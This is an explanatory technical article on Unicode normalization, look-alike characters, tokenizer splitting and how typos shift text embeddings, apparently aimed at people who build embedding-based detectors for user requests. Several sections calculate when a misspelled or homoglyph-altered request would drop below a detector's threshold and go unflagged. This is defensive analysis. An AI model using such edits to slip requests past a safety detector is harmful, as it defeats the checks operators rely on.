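Text that contains a right-to-left script such as Hebrew or Arabic first needs an extra step that puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. The prototype of the Cyrillic "а" is the Latin "a", so the two versions of "weather" have the same skeleton. Lower-case "œuvre" and "oeuvre" also have the same skeleton, because the prototype of "œ" is "o" followed by "e", whereas all four normalization forms leave "œ" unchanged.

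A skeleton is a poor replacement for the original text because it preserves how the text looks but can change what it means. The prototype of the digit 1 is a lowercase L, so "chapter 1" becomes "chapter l", and an encoder trained on ordinary text would receive a letter instead of the number. The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hash codes, which programs compute only for comparison, and advises against displaying skeletons. Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, so anyone who stores them must recompute them after an update.

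Comparing skeletons sometimes matches strings that a reader could tell apart. If one string is confusable with a second, and the second with a third, the method also treats the first and third as confusable. Measuring how similar two characters look would be more precise, but the Unicode Consortium chose the simpler test because measuring similarity takes more computation and needs better data.

A program that applies both NFKC and the look-alike data still has to choose between them where they conflict, because it can get different words depending on which it applies first. According to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a post on a personal blog, the look-alike data map about 6,565 characters to visual equivalents, and 31 of those mappings conflict with NFKC. For example, NFKC turns the old long s, "ſ", into "s", which is what it means, while the look-alike data turn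 it into "f", which is what it resembles.

The standard also includes a check that detects mixed alphabets without changing the text. The check looks up the scripts in which each character can occur and tests whether all the characters share at least one. "Weather" with one Cyrillic letter fails, but a word written entirely in Cyrillic letters passes even if it looks like an English one. The check works better on single words than on whole requests, because an ordinary English sentence that quotes a Russian name in Cyrillic also fails.

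### What tokenizers do before they split the text

Uncased BERT lowercases text and strips accents. It also removes control characters, replaces every kind of whitespace with an ordinary space and puts spaces around Chinese characters, according to Hugging Face's *Normalizers*. It strips accents by applying NFD and deleting the separated accents, which turns both spellings of "café" into "cafe".

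Accent stripping merges different words as well as spelling variants. For example, "résumé" and "resume" become the same string and get the same embedding. In *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs*, an opinion piece with several case studies, Gorman and Pinter (2025) argue that removing accents and encoding them inconsistently both harm language models. Accent stripping may make a detector more stable but leave it unable to tell some words apart.

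SentencePiece, a widely used open-source tokenizer library, follows NFKC more closely. According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, the default is a variant of NFKC with extra handling of spaces. The default merges full-width letters with ordinary ones but keeps accents and capitals. The library doesn't implement NFKC completely, because it works from a table of replacements and applies the longest match at each point, so a few equivalent strings can remain different. Developers can choose rules that ignore case, write their own, or select "identity", which turns normalization off. SentencePiece stores the chosen rule in the model file, so the same rule applies whenever someone uses that file.

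Byte-level tokenizers first map each byte to a visible character. This merges nothing, so the two spellings of "café" keep different tokens unless the developer adds a normalizer such as NFC.

The following table compares the strings after these first steps and before any splitting.

| Tokenizer | Two spellings of "café" | "ｔｅａ" and "tea" | "Hokkaidō" and "Hokkaido" | Cyrillic and Latin "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
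| Uncased BERT | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| SentencePiece, default | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| SentencePiece, "identity" | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Byte-level, no added normalizer | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| embeddinggemma, qwen3-embedding | Not stated by Ollama | Not stated by Ollama | Not stated by Ollama | Not stated by Ollama |
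| Hosted encoders | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider |

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, recommends the two named encoders, both current models, in its documentation, along with the older all-minilm. Ollama doesn't describe how they normalize text. Developers can usually find out for open models, because the tokenizer comes with the weights. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* shows how to load a tokenizer, call its normalizer on a test string and print the result.

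Faults in a hosted encoder can be hard to explain because customers see only the text they send and the vector they receive. In *Issue with text-embedding-004 Returning Identical Vectors for Specific Languages*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that one of the company's encoders had begun returning the same vector for every input in certain languages. The user suspected that the problem affected languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, Thai and Japanese. The report doesn't establish the cause, which could be unknown tokens or a fault elsewhere in the service.

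### When "Hokkaidō" matched "Éire"

The settings a model's developers chose protect a detector only if the software that runs the model applies them. The April 2026 web page *mxbai-embed-large thinks "Hokkaidō" and "Éire" are the same word* describes a case in which the software apparently did not. The model, mxbai-embed-large, is a popular open encoder derived from BERT. When run through Ollama, it gave "Hokkaidō" a cosine similarity of 0.51 to "Hokkaido" and 1.00 to "Éire", the Irish name for Ireland.

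Hugging Face's version of the tokenizer avoids this problem by stripping the accent from "Hokkaidō", which produces the same token as for "Hokkaido". In the author's test, nine of ten accented words got the same tokens as their plain spellings. The exception was "Łódź", because Unicode treats "Ł" as a letter in its own right, so NFD doesn't separate the stroke from the "L".

According to the page, Ollama left the accents in place. BERT's word-splitting method replaces a whole word with the unknown token, [UNK], if it can't build every part of the word from its vocabulary. So "Hokkaidō" and "Éire" both became [UNK] between a start marker and an end marker, and got the same embedding.

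The similarities fit this explanation well. The number of near-identical pairs hardly changed when the author raised the cut-off for counting them from 0.80 to 0.99, whereas random distortion would have produced a range of values. "São Paulo" did not collapse with the other words because its second word has no accent and keeps its own token. The average similarity between different accented words was 0.904. If this average covers the ten words in the tokenizer test, 36 of the 45 pairs don't involve "São Paulo" and should score 1.00. The other nine would then average 0.52, close to the roughly 0.5 that the page reports for them.

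The page contains a counting error. It lists 361 of 380 comparisons between different words in a larger test as near 1.00, but the number should be 342, since "São Paulo" is the only exception among the 20 words. 361 is 19 times 19, so it probably includes 19 comparisons of a word with itself. The error doesn't affect the main finding.

The author also tested two other encoders derived from BERT. All the figures below are average cosine similarities.

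| Encoder run through Ollama | Same word, with and without accents | Different words, both with accents | Different words, no accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| mxbai-embed-large | 0.511 | 0.904 | 0.513 |
| nomic-embed-text | 0.888 | 0.992 | 0.426 |
| all-minilm | 0.240 | 0.875 | 0.214 |

For mxbai-embed-large and all-minilm, removing the accents from a word changed its embedding about as much as replacing it with an unrelated word. The result for nomic-embed-text is harder to interpret because different accented words had almost indistinguishable embeddings, but each also stayed fairly close to its plain spelling. The page lists no tokens for this encoder, so the same explanation may not apply.

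A detector with this fault could flag unrelated text and miss close matches. If it stored the single word "Zürich" as a reference example, it would give "café" a score of 1.00 and flag it at any threshold, but "Zurich" would score around 0.51 and pass at WSO2's default threshold of 0.65. The effect would be smaller for longer requests, because words without accents keep their own tokens. The collapse can still affect large collections of short texts. In Wikidata, a public database of facts, the author found 147,687 pairs of different entries with similarities of at least 0.95, all involving accented text.

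Why Ollama kept the accents is less certain. According to the page, the fault comes from converting models from Hugging Face's format to GGUF, the file format that Ollama loads, and will appear in every BERT-derived encoder converted this way. This explanation is doubtful because llama.cpp, the open-source program for running language models that GGUF comes from, strips accents when its tokenizer runs, so converting the file wouldn't by itself remove that step. iamlemec (2024) added accent stripping through NFD in *Improve BERT tokenization for accented characters and non-latin scripts*, which the project accepted in February 2024. Code in a later change, *Unicode codepoint flags for custom regexs*, still goes through the decomposed text and skips the accents.

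The fault may be in Ollama's own code. Its package documentation, *model* (2025), shows that Ollama has had a separate tokenizer for BERT's splitting method since version 0.12.0. If that tokenizer doesn't strip accents, even a correctly converted model would produce the reported results. The documentation lists the tokenizer's functions but not their code, so this is a guess.

Accent handling and tokenizer mismatches have needed attention in llama.cpp before. In *Tokenizer difference*, dranger003 reported a mismatch for nomic-embed-text but didn't mention accents. A later llama.cpp release, *vocab : refactor normalizer flags into options struct, add strip_accents*, added a separate setting for accent stripping. Neither confirms the diagnosis from April 2026, which rests on one person's account. But that person published the test scripts and a copy of the model file, so others can repeat the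 measurements.

Developers can check for the fault without knowing its cause. They can embed "Hokkaidō", "Hokkaido" and "Éire" with the exact software the detector will use, and compare the three pairwise similarities. "Hokkaidō" and "Hokkaido" should have a similarity of 1.00 if the encoder strips accents, and may have a lower one if it keeps them. A similarity of 1.00 between "Hokkaidō" and "Éire" means that the software lost the words before encoding them.

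## How one changed character alters the tokens

Normalization leaves misspellings and look-alike letters unchanged, so they reach the splitting algorithm, which builds each word from a fixed vocabulary of pieces. The common algorithms (WordPiece, byte-pair encoding and the unigram method) all tend to keep a frequent word whole but can produce quite different tokens when one letter changes. The examples below use small invented vocabularies to split "weather" and then "wether", which lacks the "a".

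### WordPiece: longest match first

BERT splits words into tokens with WordPiece, which takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder until nothing is left (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). Pieces that continue a word begin with "##", so "ther" and "##ther" are different tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary contains "weather", "we" and "##ther". The tokenizer keeps "weather" as one token. It splits "wether" into "we", the longest match at the start, and "##ther", so the two spellings share no tokens even though they differ by only one letter.

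If nothing in the vocabulary matches the next characters, WordPiece discards the pieces it has already found and replaces the whole word with [UNK]. In a toy vocabulary from Song and colleagues, "abcdx" is a single token. Changing the "x" to "z" produces four tokens, and deleting the "x" produces [UNK] because the vocabulary has no "##d".

The method also never goes back to try a shorter match. With the entries "ab", "a" and "##bc", it takes "ab" from "abc", finds no "##c" and returns [UNK], although "a" and "##bc" would have covered the word. Real vocabularies mostly avoid this by including single characters. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) notes that such a vocabulary can represent any word built from those characters, so unknown words come mainly from characters that the vocabulary lacks.

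### Byte-pair encoding: learned merges

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted byte-pair encoding, a data compression technique, to split words into smaller units. Training starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this thousands of times. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the learned merges in the same order.

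With six invented merges, the two spellings develop like this:

| Merge | "weather" | "wether" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | w e a t h e r | w e t h e r |
| t + h | w e a th e r | w e th e r |
| e + r | w e a th er | w e th er |
| th + er | w e a ther | w e ther |
| e + a | w ea ther | no change |
| w + ea | wea ther | no change |
| wea + ther | weather | no change |

The missing "a" blocks the fourth merge, and the last two merges depend on it, so "wether" ends up as three tokens.

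Deleting a word's last letter can cause a rarer problem. In the training text of Sennrich and colleagues, the merges always turned "safeguar" into "safeguard", so typing "safeguar" would produce a symbol that the model had not been trained on. They saw no such case in their tests, and suggest undoing merges until every symbol is one the model was trained on.

### Unigram: the most probable split

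Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed a method that gives every vocabulary entry a probability and chooses among all possible splits. The probability of a split into pieces $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ is the product

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_M) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} p(x_i) ,$$

and the tokenizer picks the split with the highest value. Suppose "weather" has probability 0.002, "wea" 0.001, "we" 0.02, "ther" 0.005, "the" 0.05 and each single letter 0.01. Keeping "weather" whole scores 0.002, far above "wea" + "ther" at 0.000005. For "wether", the best split is "we" + "ther" at 0.0001, ten times as probable as "we" + "the" + "r".

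This is the default method in the SentencePiece tokenizer library. SentencePiece replaces each space with a special character before it splits the text, according to *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022), so an added or missing space also changes the tokens.

### What survives of an unfamiliar character

"Wether" contains only ordinary letters. If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin one in "weather", the resulting tokens depend on whether the vocabulary includes the Cyrillic letter and, if not, on how the tokenizer handles missing characters.

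| Outcome | Tokens | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The whole word becomes unknown | [UNK] | Only that something stood there |
| The word breaks into known pieces | we, ##а, ##ther | Every character, but not the word as a unit |
| The character becomes raw bytes | we, 208, 176, ther | Every character, one of them as two byte values |

If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin "a" in "weather", a WordPiece tokenizer turns the whole word into [UNK] when its vocabulary lacks the Cyrillic letter, and splits the word into pieces when it has the letter. Tokenizers with byte fallback include all 256 byte values in their vocabulary and use them to encode any character it lacks. Byte-pair encoding without byte fallback produces "w", "e", [UNK] and "ther", so only the replaced letter is lost.

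An unknown word changes the embedding of a sentence less than it changed those of the single place names in the Ollama case. "The weather is lovely today." has eight tokens if every word is one token and the encoder adds a start and an end marker. Under mean pooling, [UNK] in place of "weather" supplies one of the eight vectors, or 12.5% of the average. If the tokenizer instead splits the misspelled word into "we", two bytes and "ther", these pieces supply four of eleven vectors, or 36%. Byte fallback preserves the text better but gives the odd spelling more weight. Which case moves the embedding further depends on whether the encoder has learned to recognize the word from its pieces.

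### Characters and bytes as the limiting case

A model can avoid learned pieces by using single characters or bytes as its tokens. Changing a character then can't break a word into smaller pieces, because the word is already fully split. In bytes, "weather" is always 119, 101, 97, 116, 104, 101, 114. Dropping the "a" removes the 97, and replacing it with the Cyrillic "а" puts 208 and 176 in its place. The other six bytes stay the same.

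In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) adapted Google's multilingual mT5, which uses SentencePiece, to read bytes instead. The resulting model needs only the 256 byte values and three special tokens. They argue that in an ordinary model, a typo or a change in spelling or capitalization can completely change a word's tokens, and they report that the byte version performs better on corrupted text.

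Models that read bytes instead of tokens must process longer sequences. Across mT5's training text, one SentencePiece token covers 4.1 bytes on average, ranging from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer. A transformer compares every position with every other, so a sequence 4.1 times as long requires about 17 times as many comparisons. Accuracy on clean English text hardly suffers. On GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, the smallest byte model scored 80.5 against 75.6 for an mT5 of equal size, while the largest scored 90.1 against 90.7. Xue and colleagues think the small byte model does better because mT5 uses most of its parameters to store its vocabulary.

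Byte-level input helps only when the altered text still shares most of its bytes with the original. The full-width "ｔｅａ" takes nine bytes, none of which occur in "tea", so a byte-level model has to learn from its training data that the two are related.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Comparing existing models reveals little about tokenizers, because the models also differ in size and training. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026, first released in December 2025) therefore trained 14 language models with the same architecture and starting values, on the same documents in the same order. Each uses the tokenizer of a different existing model and has about a billion parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary.

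All the models were trained on about 100 billion tokens, which came to 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and up to 477 gigabytes for the others. To check whether this difference mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text and found the same pattern of robustness.

The core of the test is 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers wrote altered versions with typing errors, look-alike letters, added or missing accents, and other changes that people make in practice. With additional questions on arithmetic and science, the set has 4,941 items. The result is the relative drop in accuracy,

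$$\frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{original}}} ,$$

so a model that falls from 90% to 72% has a drop of 0.20. The table shows seven of the 14 tokenizers. The last column averages over all kinds of change and includes the other languages.

| Tokenizer | Method | Spelling and grammar errors (English) | Homoglyphs (English) | Unicode styling (English) | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
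| TokenMonster | Own method | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | Unigram | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | Bytes | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | Byte-pair encoding | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2 | Byte-pair encoding | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Aya | Byte-pair encoding | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

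Normalization makes the largest difference. Unicode styling, such as putting letters inside circles, cut the accuracy of 13 of the models by at least half. XGLM's accuracy fell by only 0.11 because its tokenizer applies NFKC, which turns styled letters into plain ones before splitting the text into tokens. ByT5 had the smallest drop for English spelling and grammar errors but did no better than average on styled letters.

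Small differences in the homoglyph column mean little. If that test used all 40 English questions, one more wrong answer would add nearly 0.03. The gap between XGLM and Aya would then be about ten questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. The multilingual BERT tokenizer, mBERT, did better than average on this test even though it is the only one of the 14 that uses [UNK] for words it can't build from its vocabulary. Its vocabulary may contain the substituted letters, so the words would have broken into pieces instead of being replaced by [UNK].

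TokenMonster had the smallest drop overall, despite a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens learned from English alone. It looks ahead before choosing a token, and it skips characters that aren't in its vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it represents a word more consistently. Unlike many tokenizers, it doesn't have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front. However, its model had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 0.76 compared with an average of 0.84.

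Individual cases show several ways for one small change to do harm:

- Replacing "week" with "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made six of the 14 models answer wrongly. Both words are single tokens, so nothing broke up. The models received a different, perfectly ordinary word.
- Leaving out the space in the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("number of days") led Llama's tokenizer to produce "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The second piece joins the end of one word to the start of the next.
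- mBERT's tokenizer turned the correctly spelled Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") into [UNK] but split the misspelling "inekin" into two known pieces.

Larger models were only slightly more robust. With Llama's tokenizer, the average drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 0.22 at seven billion. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than model size. They can't say which feature of a tokenizer is responsible, because the 14 tokenizers differ in vocabulary, training text, normalization and splitting method all at once.

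### The same string, split in an unusual way

A typo changes both the string and how it is split into tokens. To study the effect of the split alone, researchers keep the string the same and give the model different tokens for it. Kudo shows two ways to split "Hello world": "Hell", "o", "world" (token IDs 13586, 137, 255) and "H", "ello", "world" (320, 7363, 255).

*Broken Tokens?* tested three instruction-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters on 20 benchmarks. Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests and good responses. The table shows the share of normal performance that each model kept.

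| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The often-quoted 93.4% is thus the best of three results. These shares also overstate how much ability the models keep on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. On a set of hard science questions, OLMo-2's score fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with single-character tokens. That counts as keeping 42% of its performance, but guessing among four answers would score about 25%.

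Much of the tolerance appeared during instruction tuning. Models without this tuning responded to character-by-character input with garbled text, although they could interpret much of it. When prompted to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, the untuned Llama model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned one 92.0%. But when the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a correct word with an odd split, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models could usually identify an oddly split word, but they distinguished poorly between an odd split and a misspelling.

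The July 2026 study by Ghosh and Jyothi extended this work to 27 languages and six tasks. On average across languages, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its accuracy, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B 9.9% when the text was split at random. When it was split into single characters, they lost 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

Longer input causes only part of the drop in accuracy. With the alternative splits limited to at most 5% more tokens than normal, accuracy on science questions still fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points across the 24 languages listed. It fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian and 0.1 in English, and rose slightly in French.

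Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that tolerance of odd splits is weaker in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits more finely. Their statistical analysis supports a narrower claim, because it compares questions within each language and covers only four languages. Each additional token per word cut the odds of a correct answer under an odd split to about a third in English, but lowered them by only about 13% in Basque and Italian. Finely split languages also tend to have less training text, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

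They also trained a model on many different splits of the same English examples. Accuracy rose in every condition, but the gap barely changed. Random splits reduced accuracy by 8.5% before the training and by 8.6% after its most successful version. Single-character splits reduced it by 16.0% before and 15.5% after.

### From generated answers to embeddings

Models that generate text are a poor guide to how a detector's encoder reacts to such splits. Ghosh and Jyothi's retrieval test, which matched sentences with their translations by comparing embeddings, provides evidence of this. Widely used European languages had the largest losses, yet several of them, including English, French and Russian, were among the most stable when Qwen and Gemma answered questions. However, those languages also had the highest retrieval scores, so their scores had more room to drop. Each embedding was also only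 the last token's vector, so the results may not carry over to encoders that average token vectors.

A benchmark also measures only whether an answer is right, and a shift too small to change an answer can still push a detector's score below the threshold. The Llama models seem to recognize a misspelled word while also detecting that it is misspelled. If an encoder does the same, detecting the misspelling could be enough to move the embedding.

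Encoders such as MiniLM are also far smaller than any model in these studies, and smaller models generally handled unusual splits worse. On a multilingual question-answering task, random splits reduced the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by 14.6% and that of the 14-billion version by 10.8%. Many encoders also lack instruction tuning, although the word-repetition test suggests that recognizing a word doesn't depend on it.

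Encoders may also do better than most text-generating models because a BERT-style encoder uses the text on both sides of each token. If a word is split into "we" and "ther", the "ther" can help the encoder interpret the "we". Most text-generating models process each token using only the text before it, so they have to work out the word when they reach its last piece.

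## How far embeddings move under character noise

If an encoder could recover nothing about a misspelled word from its pieces, each piece would count as an unrelated token. A short calculation then gives the similarity $c$ between a text and its altered version.

### A calculation with perpendicular vectors

Take a text of ten tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Mean pooling divides their sum by ten, which doesn't affect the direction, so the sums are enough for a cosine. The sum of ten such vectors has length $\sqrt{10}$. If someone deletes a word that was a single token, the remaining nine have a sum of length 3, and each shared token adds 1 to the dot product:

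$$c = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.95 .$$

If a misspelling instead breaks the word into four unrelated pieces, the new text has 13 tokens, of which nine are shared:

$$c = \frac{9}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.79 .$$

In general, replacing one of $N$ tokens with $f$ unrelated ones gives

$$c = \frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N\,(N-1+f)}} .$$

For the request with $s = 0.85$ and a threshold of 0.75, the typical new score $sc$ is 0.81 after the deletion, so the detector still flags it. After the misspelling the score is 0.67, a miss. Longer texts are safer:

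| Tokens in the text | $c$, word deleted | $c$, word becomes [UNK] | $c$, word becomes four pieces | Typical score with four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The calculation leaves out any resemblance between the pieces and the original word, and it gives every token the same weight. Most importantly, it leaves out context. An altered word also changes the vectors of its neighbours, which can move the embedding further than the table suggests. Context also makes the token vectors of a sentence more alike. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared the average of a sentence's token vectors with the vector of one random token, and found the two very close in several models of the BERT family. If a sentence had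 ten perpendicular token vectors of equal length, the similarity between their average and any one of them would be only $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32.

Suppose instead that any two token vectors have a similarity of 0.5 because they share a component that is the same in every text. The misspelling with four pieces then leaves $c$ at 0.98, but two ten-token texts with no words in common would have a similarity of 0.91 instead of 0. In both versions, the misspelling moves the embedding about a fifth of the way from "identical" to "unrelated". A raw cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the same encoder's typical score for unrelated texts. If the shared component instead carries the meaning of the particular sentence, it limits how far the embedding moves only to the extent that the encoder can still work out that meaning from the altered text.

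### Measured similarities after a typo

Direct measurements of $c$ are less common than one might expect. *Prototype Transformer* (2026), a paper about a new design for language models, includes some for the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They come from a set of 3,500 sentence pairs:

| Change | Average number of character edits | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 1.03 | 0.775 |
| Synonym | 5.89 | 0.828 |
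| Change of word form | 1.00 | 0.881 |
| Abbreviation | 7.23 | 0.894 |
| Contraction | 2.54 | 0.895 |
| Spelling variant | 1.20 | 0.956 |
| Punctuation | 1.09 | 0.983 |

A typo of about one character moved the embedding further than replacing a whole word with a synonym. Changing "color" to "colour" also takes one character, yet such variants kept a similarity of 0.956, so the size of the edit can't be the reason. Both spellings presumably appeared often in MiniLM's training data, whereas most typos appeared rarely or never.

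With $s = 0.85$, the average typo gives a typical score of 0.66. A detector would miss the request at a threshold of 0.75 and barely catch it at WSO2's default of 0.65. However, the published examples are very short, such as "He was happy." One typo should usually matter less in a request of several sentences.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured a similar shift inside a language model, using 110 pairs of prompts that differed by one substituted or transposed character in a single word. The model's vectors at the last position of the two prompts had an average similarity of 0.857. In most pairs the typo was presumably earlier in the prompt, so under the perpendicular model the vector at the last position would not have changed. It changed because context carried the typo's effect to that position.

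The same test included a second model whose input vectors encode the bytes of each token, so that tokens with similar spellings start out with similar vectors. Its average similarity was 0.879, a small improvement. Both models used GPT-2's tokenizer, so they received identical tokens.

### Nine encoders under increasing noise

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested how quickly embeddings lose their usefulness as errors accumulate. The three Amazon researchers took nine sentence encoders with 23 to 335 million parameters, among them two versions of MiniLM and several models derived from BERT. They altered between 0% and 50% of the input, at 13 levels, in four main ways:

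- replacing characters with random ones
- deleting whole words
- replacing characters with neighbours on the keyboard
- introducing errors typical of text recognition software, such as "rn" for "m"

Their main test was STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. An encoder's quality $\rho$ is the rank correlation between those ratings and its cosine similarities. Tao and colleagues fitted each encoder's results with a decay curve,

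$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A\,e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1 - A) ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of characters or words altered, $k$ is the speed of the decay, and $1 - A$ is the part of the quality that noise doesn't affect. For all nine encoders $A$ was about 1, so almost none of the quality was safe from noise.

Word deletion affected the nine encoders almost identically. Their decay rates ranged from 1.41 to 1.57, and they kept 87% to 89% of their quality with 10% of words deleted. Random characters did far more damage, and the effect varied more between encoders. Decay rates ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, and the encoders kept 51% to 63% of their quality at 10% noise.

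The fitted curves are better for comparing encoders than for predicting a particular result. With $A = 1$, the curves with the two extreme rates for character noise predict that 57% and 42% of the quality remains at 10% noise, both lower than what Tao and colleagues measured.

The two 10% figures also measure different units, characters in one case and words in the other. If each character has a one in ten chance of being replaced, a five-letter word stays intact with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. Character noise at 10% therefore damages roughly 41% of such words, while word deletion at 10% removes only 10% of them. On the decay curve for word deletion, removing 41% of the words would leave about 54% of the quality, which is within the range for character noise. Misspelling a word therefore seems to reduce quality about as much as deleting it. This estimate is rough because words vary in length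 and the noise may also have replaced spaces.

#### How many tokens an edit changes

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of noise to tokenization. They counted how many tokens have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original token sequence into the altered one, and divided that count by the original sequence's length. In the invented WordPiece vocabulary from the previous section, misspelling "weather" as "wether" requires two token changes, because "we" replaces "weather" and "##ther" is inserted, while deleting the word requires one.

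| Tokenizer | 10% of words deleted | 10% of characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Byte-pair encoding (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

At every noise level, character noise caused 4 to 10 times as many token changes as word deletion at the same rate. Much of this difference arises because a text has more characters than words, so the same rate produces more edits. The difference per edit was much smaller, with a single character edit changing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and a single word deletion changing 1.0 to 1.7.

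The number of token changes alone doesn't determine how far an embedding moves. Tao and colleagues state that, for the same number of token changes, a word edit moves the embedding about three times as far as a character edit. This agrees with the estimate above. One misspelling changes two or three times as many tokens as one deletion, but each change has about a third of the effect, so the totals are similar. The perpendicular model, in which four pieces move the embedding much farther than a deletion does, exaggerates the difference because real encoders recover some information from the pieces.

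The number of token changes also does not predict which encoder is most robust. GTR-T5's tokenizer produced the most token changes under character noise, but GTR-T5 had the slowest decay of the nine encoders (5.68). A BGE model had the fastest decay (8.70), although its WordPiece tokenizer produced fewer changes.

The tokenizer seems to influence how much encoders differ. Tao and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the encoders' curves by their mean. This ratio was 14.2% for all nine encoders under character noise, 8.6% for those with BERT's WordPiece tokenizer, and 5.6% for the MiniLM group. The two MiniLM models also share an architecture, so their tokenizer may not be the only reason they behave alike.

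Tao and colleagues also varied the token changes more directly by keeping the share of altered characters constant but grouping them into longer and longer runs. Scattered single characters caused 0.73 token changes per original token, and runs of 12 characters caused 0.36. The differences between encoders shrank from 14.3% to 5.6%. Altıntaş and colleagues likewise observed in the text-generating models of *TokSuite* that tokenizers which keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typing noise.

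Tokenization explains only part of the loss. Tao and colleagues trained a character-level encoder for comparison, and it kept 70% of its quality at 10% character noise, while three encoders with ordinary tokenizers kept 49% to 55%. The character-level encoder's tokens could not break apart, so broken tokens cannot explain the 30% it lost.

#### Noisy searches in a clean collection

Another of their tests is closer to what a detector does. It uses SciFact, in which an encoder must find the scientific abstracts that bear on a claim. Tao and colleagues altered only the claim and left the stored abstracts clean, much as a detector compares a user's misspelled request with correctly spelled reference examples. They scored each search by how near the top of the first ten results the right abstracts appeared. At 10% character noise, the encoders kept 56% to 77% of their normal score, compared with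 92% to 97% at 10% word deletion.

A developer can't assume that one encoder's tolerance for typos applies to another. When Tao and colleagues compared clean and altered texts pair by pair, the choice of encoder explained 14% of the variation in similarity under word deletion and 60% under character noise.

### Five commercial encoders

All nine of those encoders are open models, but many services buy embeddings from a provider. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested five commercial encoders on scientific papers, news articles and American legislation, all with summaries. They made superficial edits that kept each document's meaning, by capitalizing random letters, deleting every tenth character, or replacing some letters with digits. They also made semantic edits that changed the meaning, for example by shuffling the words or the sentences.

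They then compared the original document with each version. An ideal encoder would place the superficially edited text closest to the original, the summary next, and the semantically edited text furthest away. This ranking gives three pairwise comparisons. The robustness score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Legislation | News | Scientific papers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.298 | 0.319 |
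| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.311 | 0.295 | 0.123 | 0.243 |
| Voyage voyage-3-large | 0.316 | 0.324 | 0.047 | 0.229 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.164 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Character-by-character comparison | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.333 |

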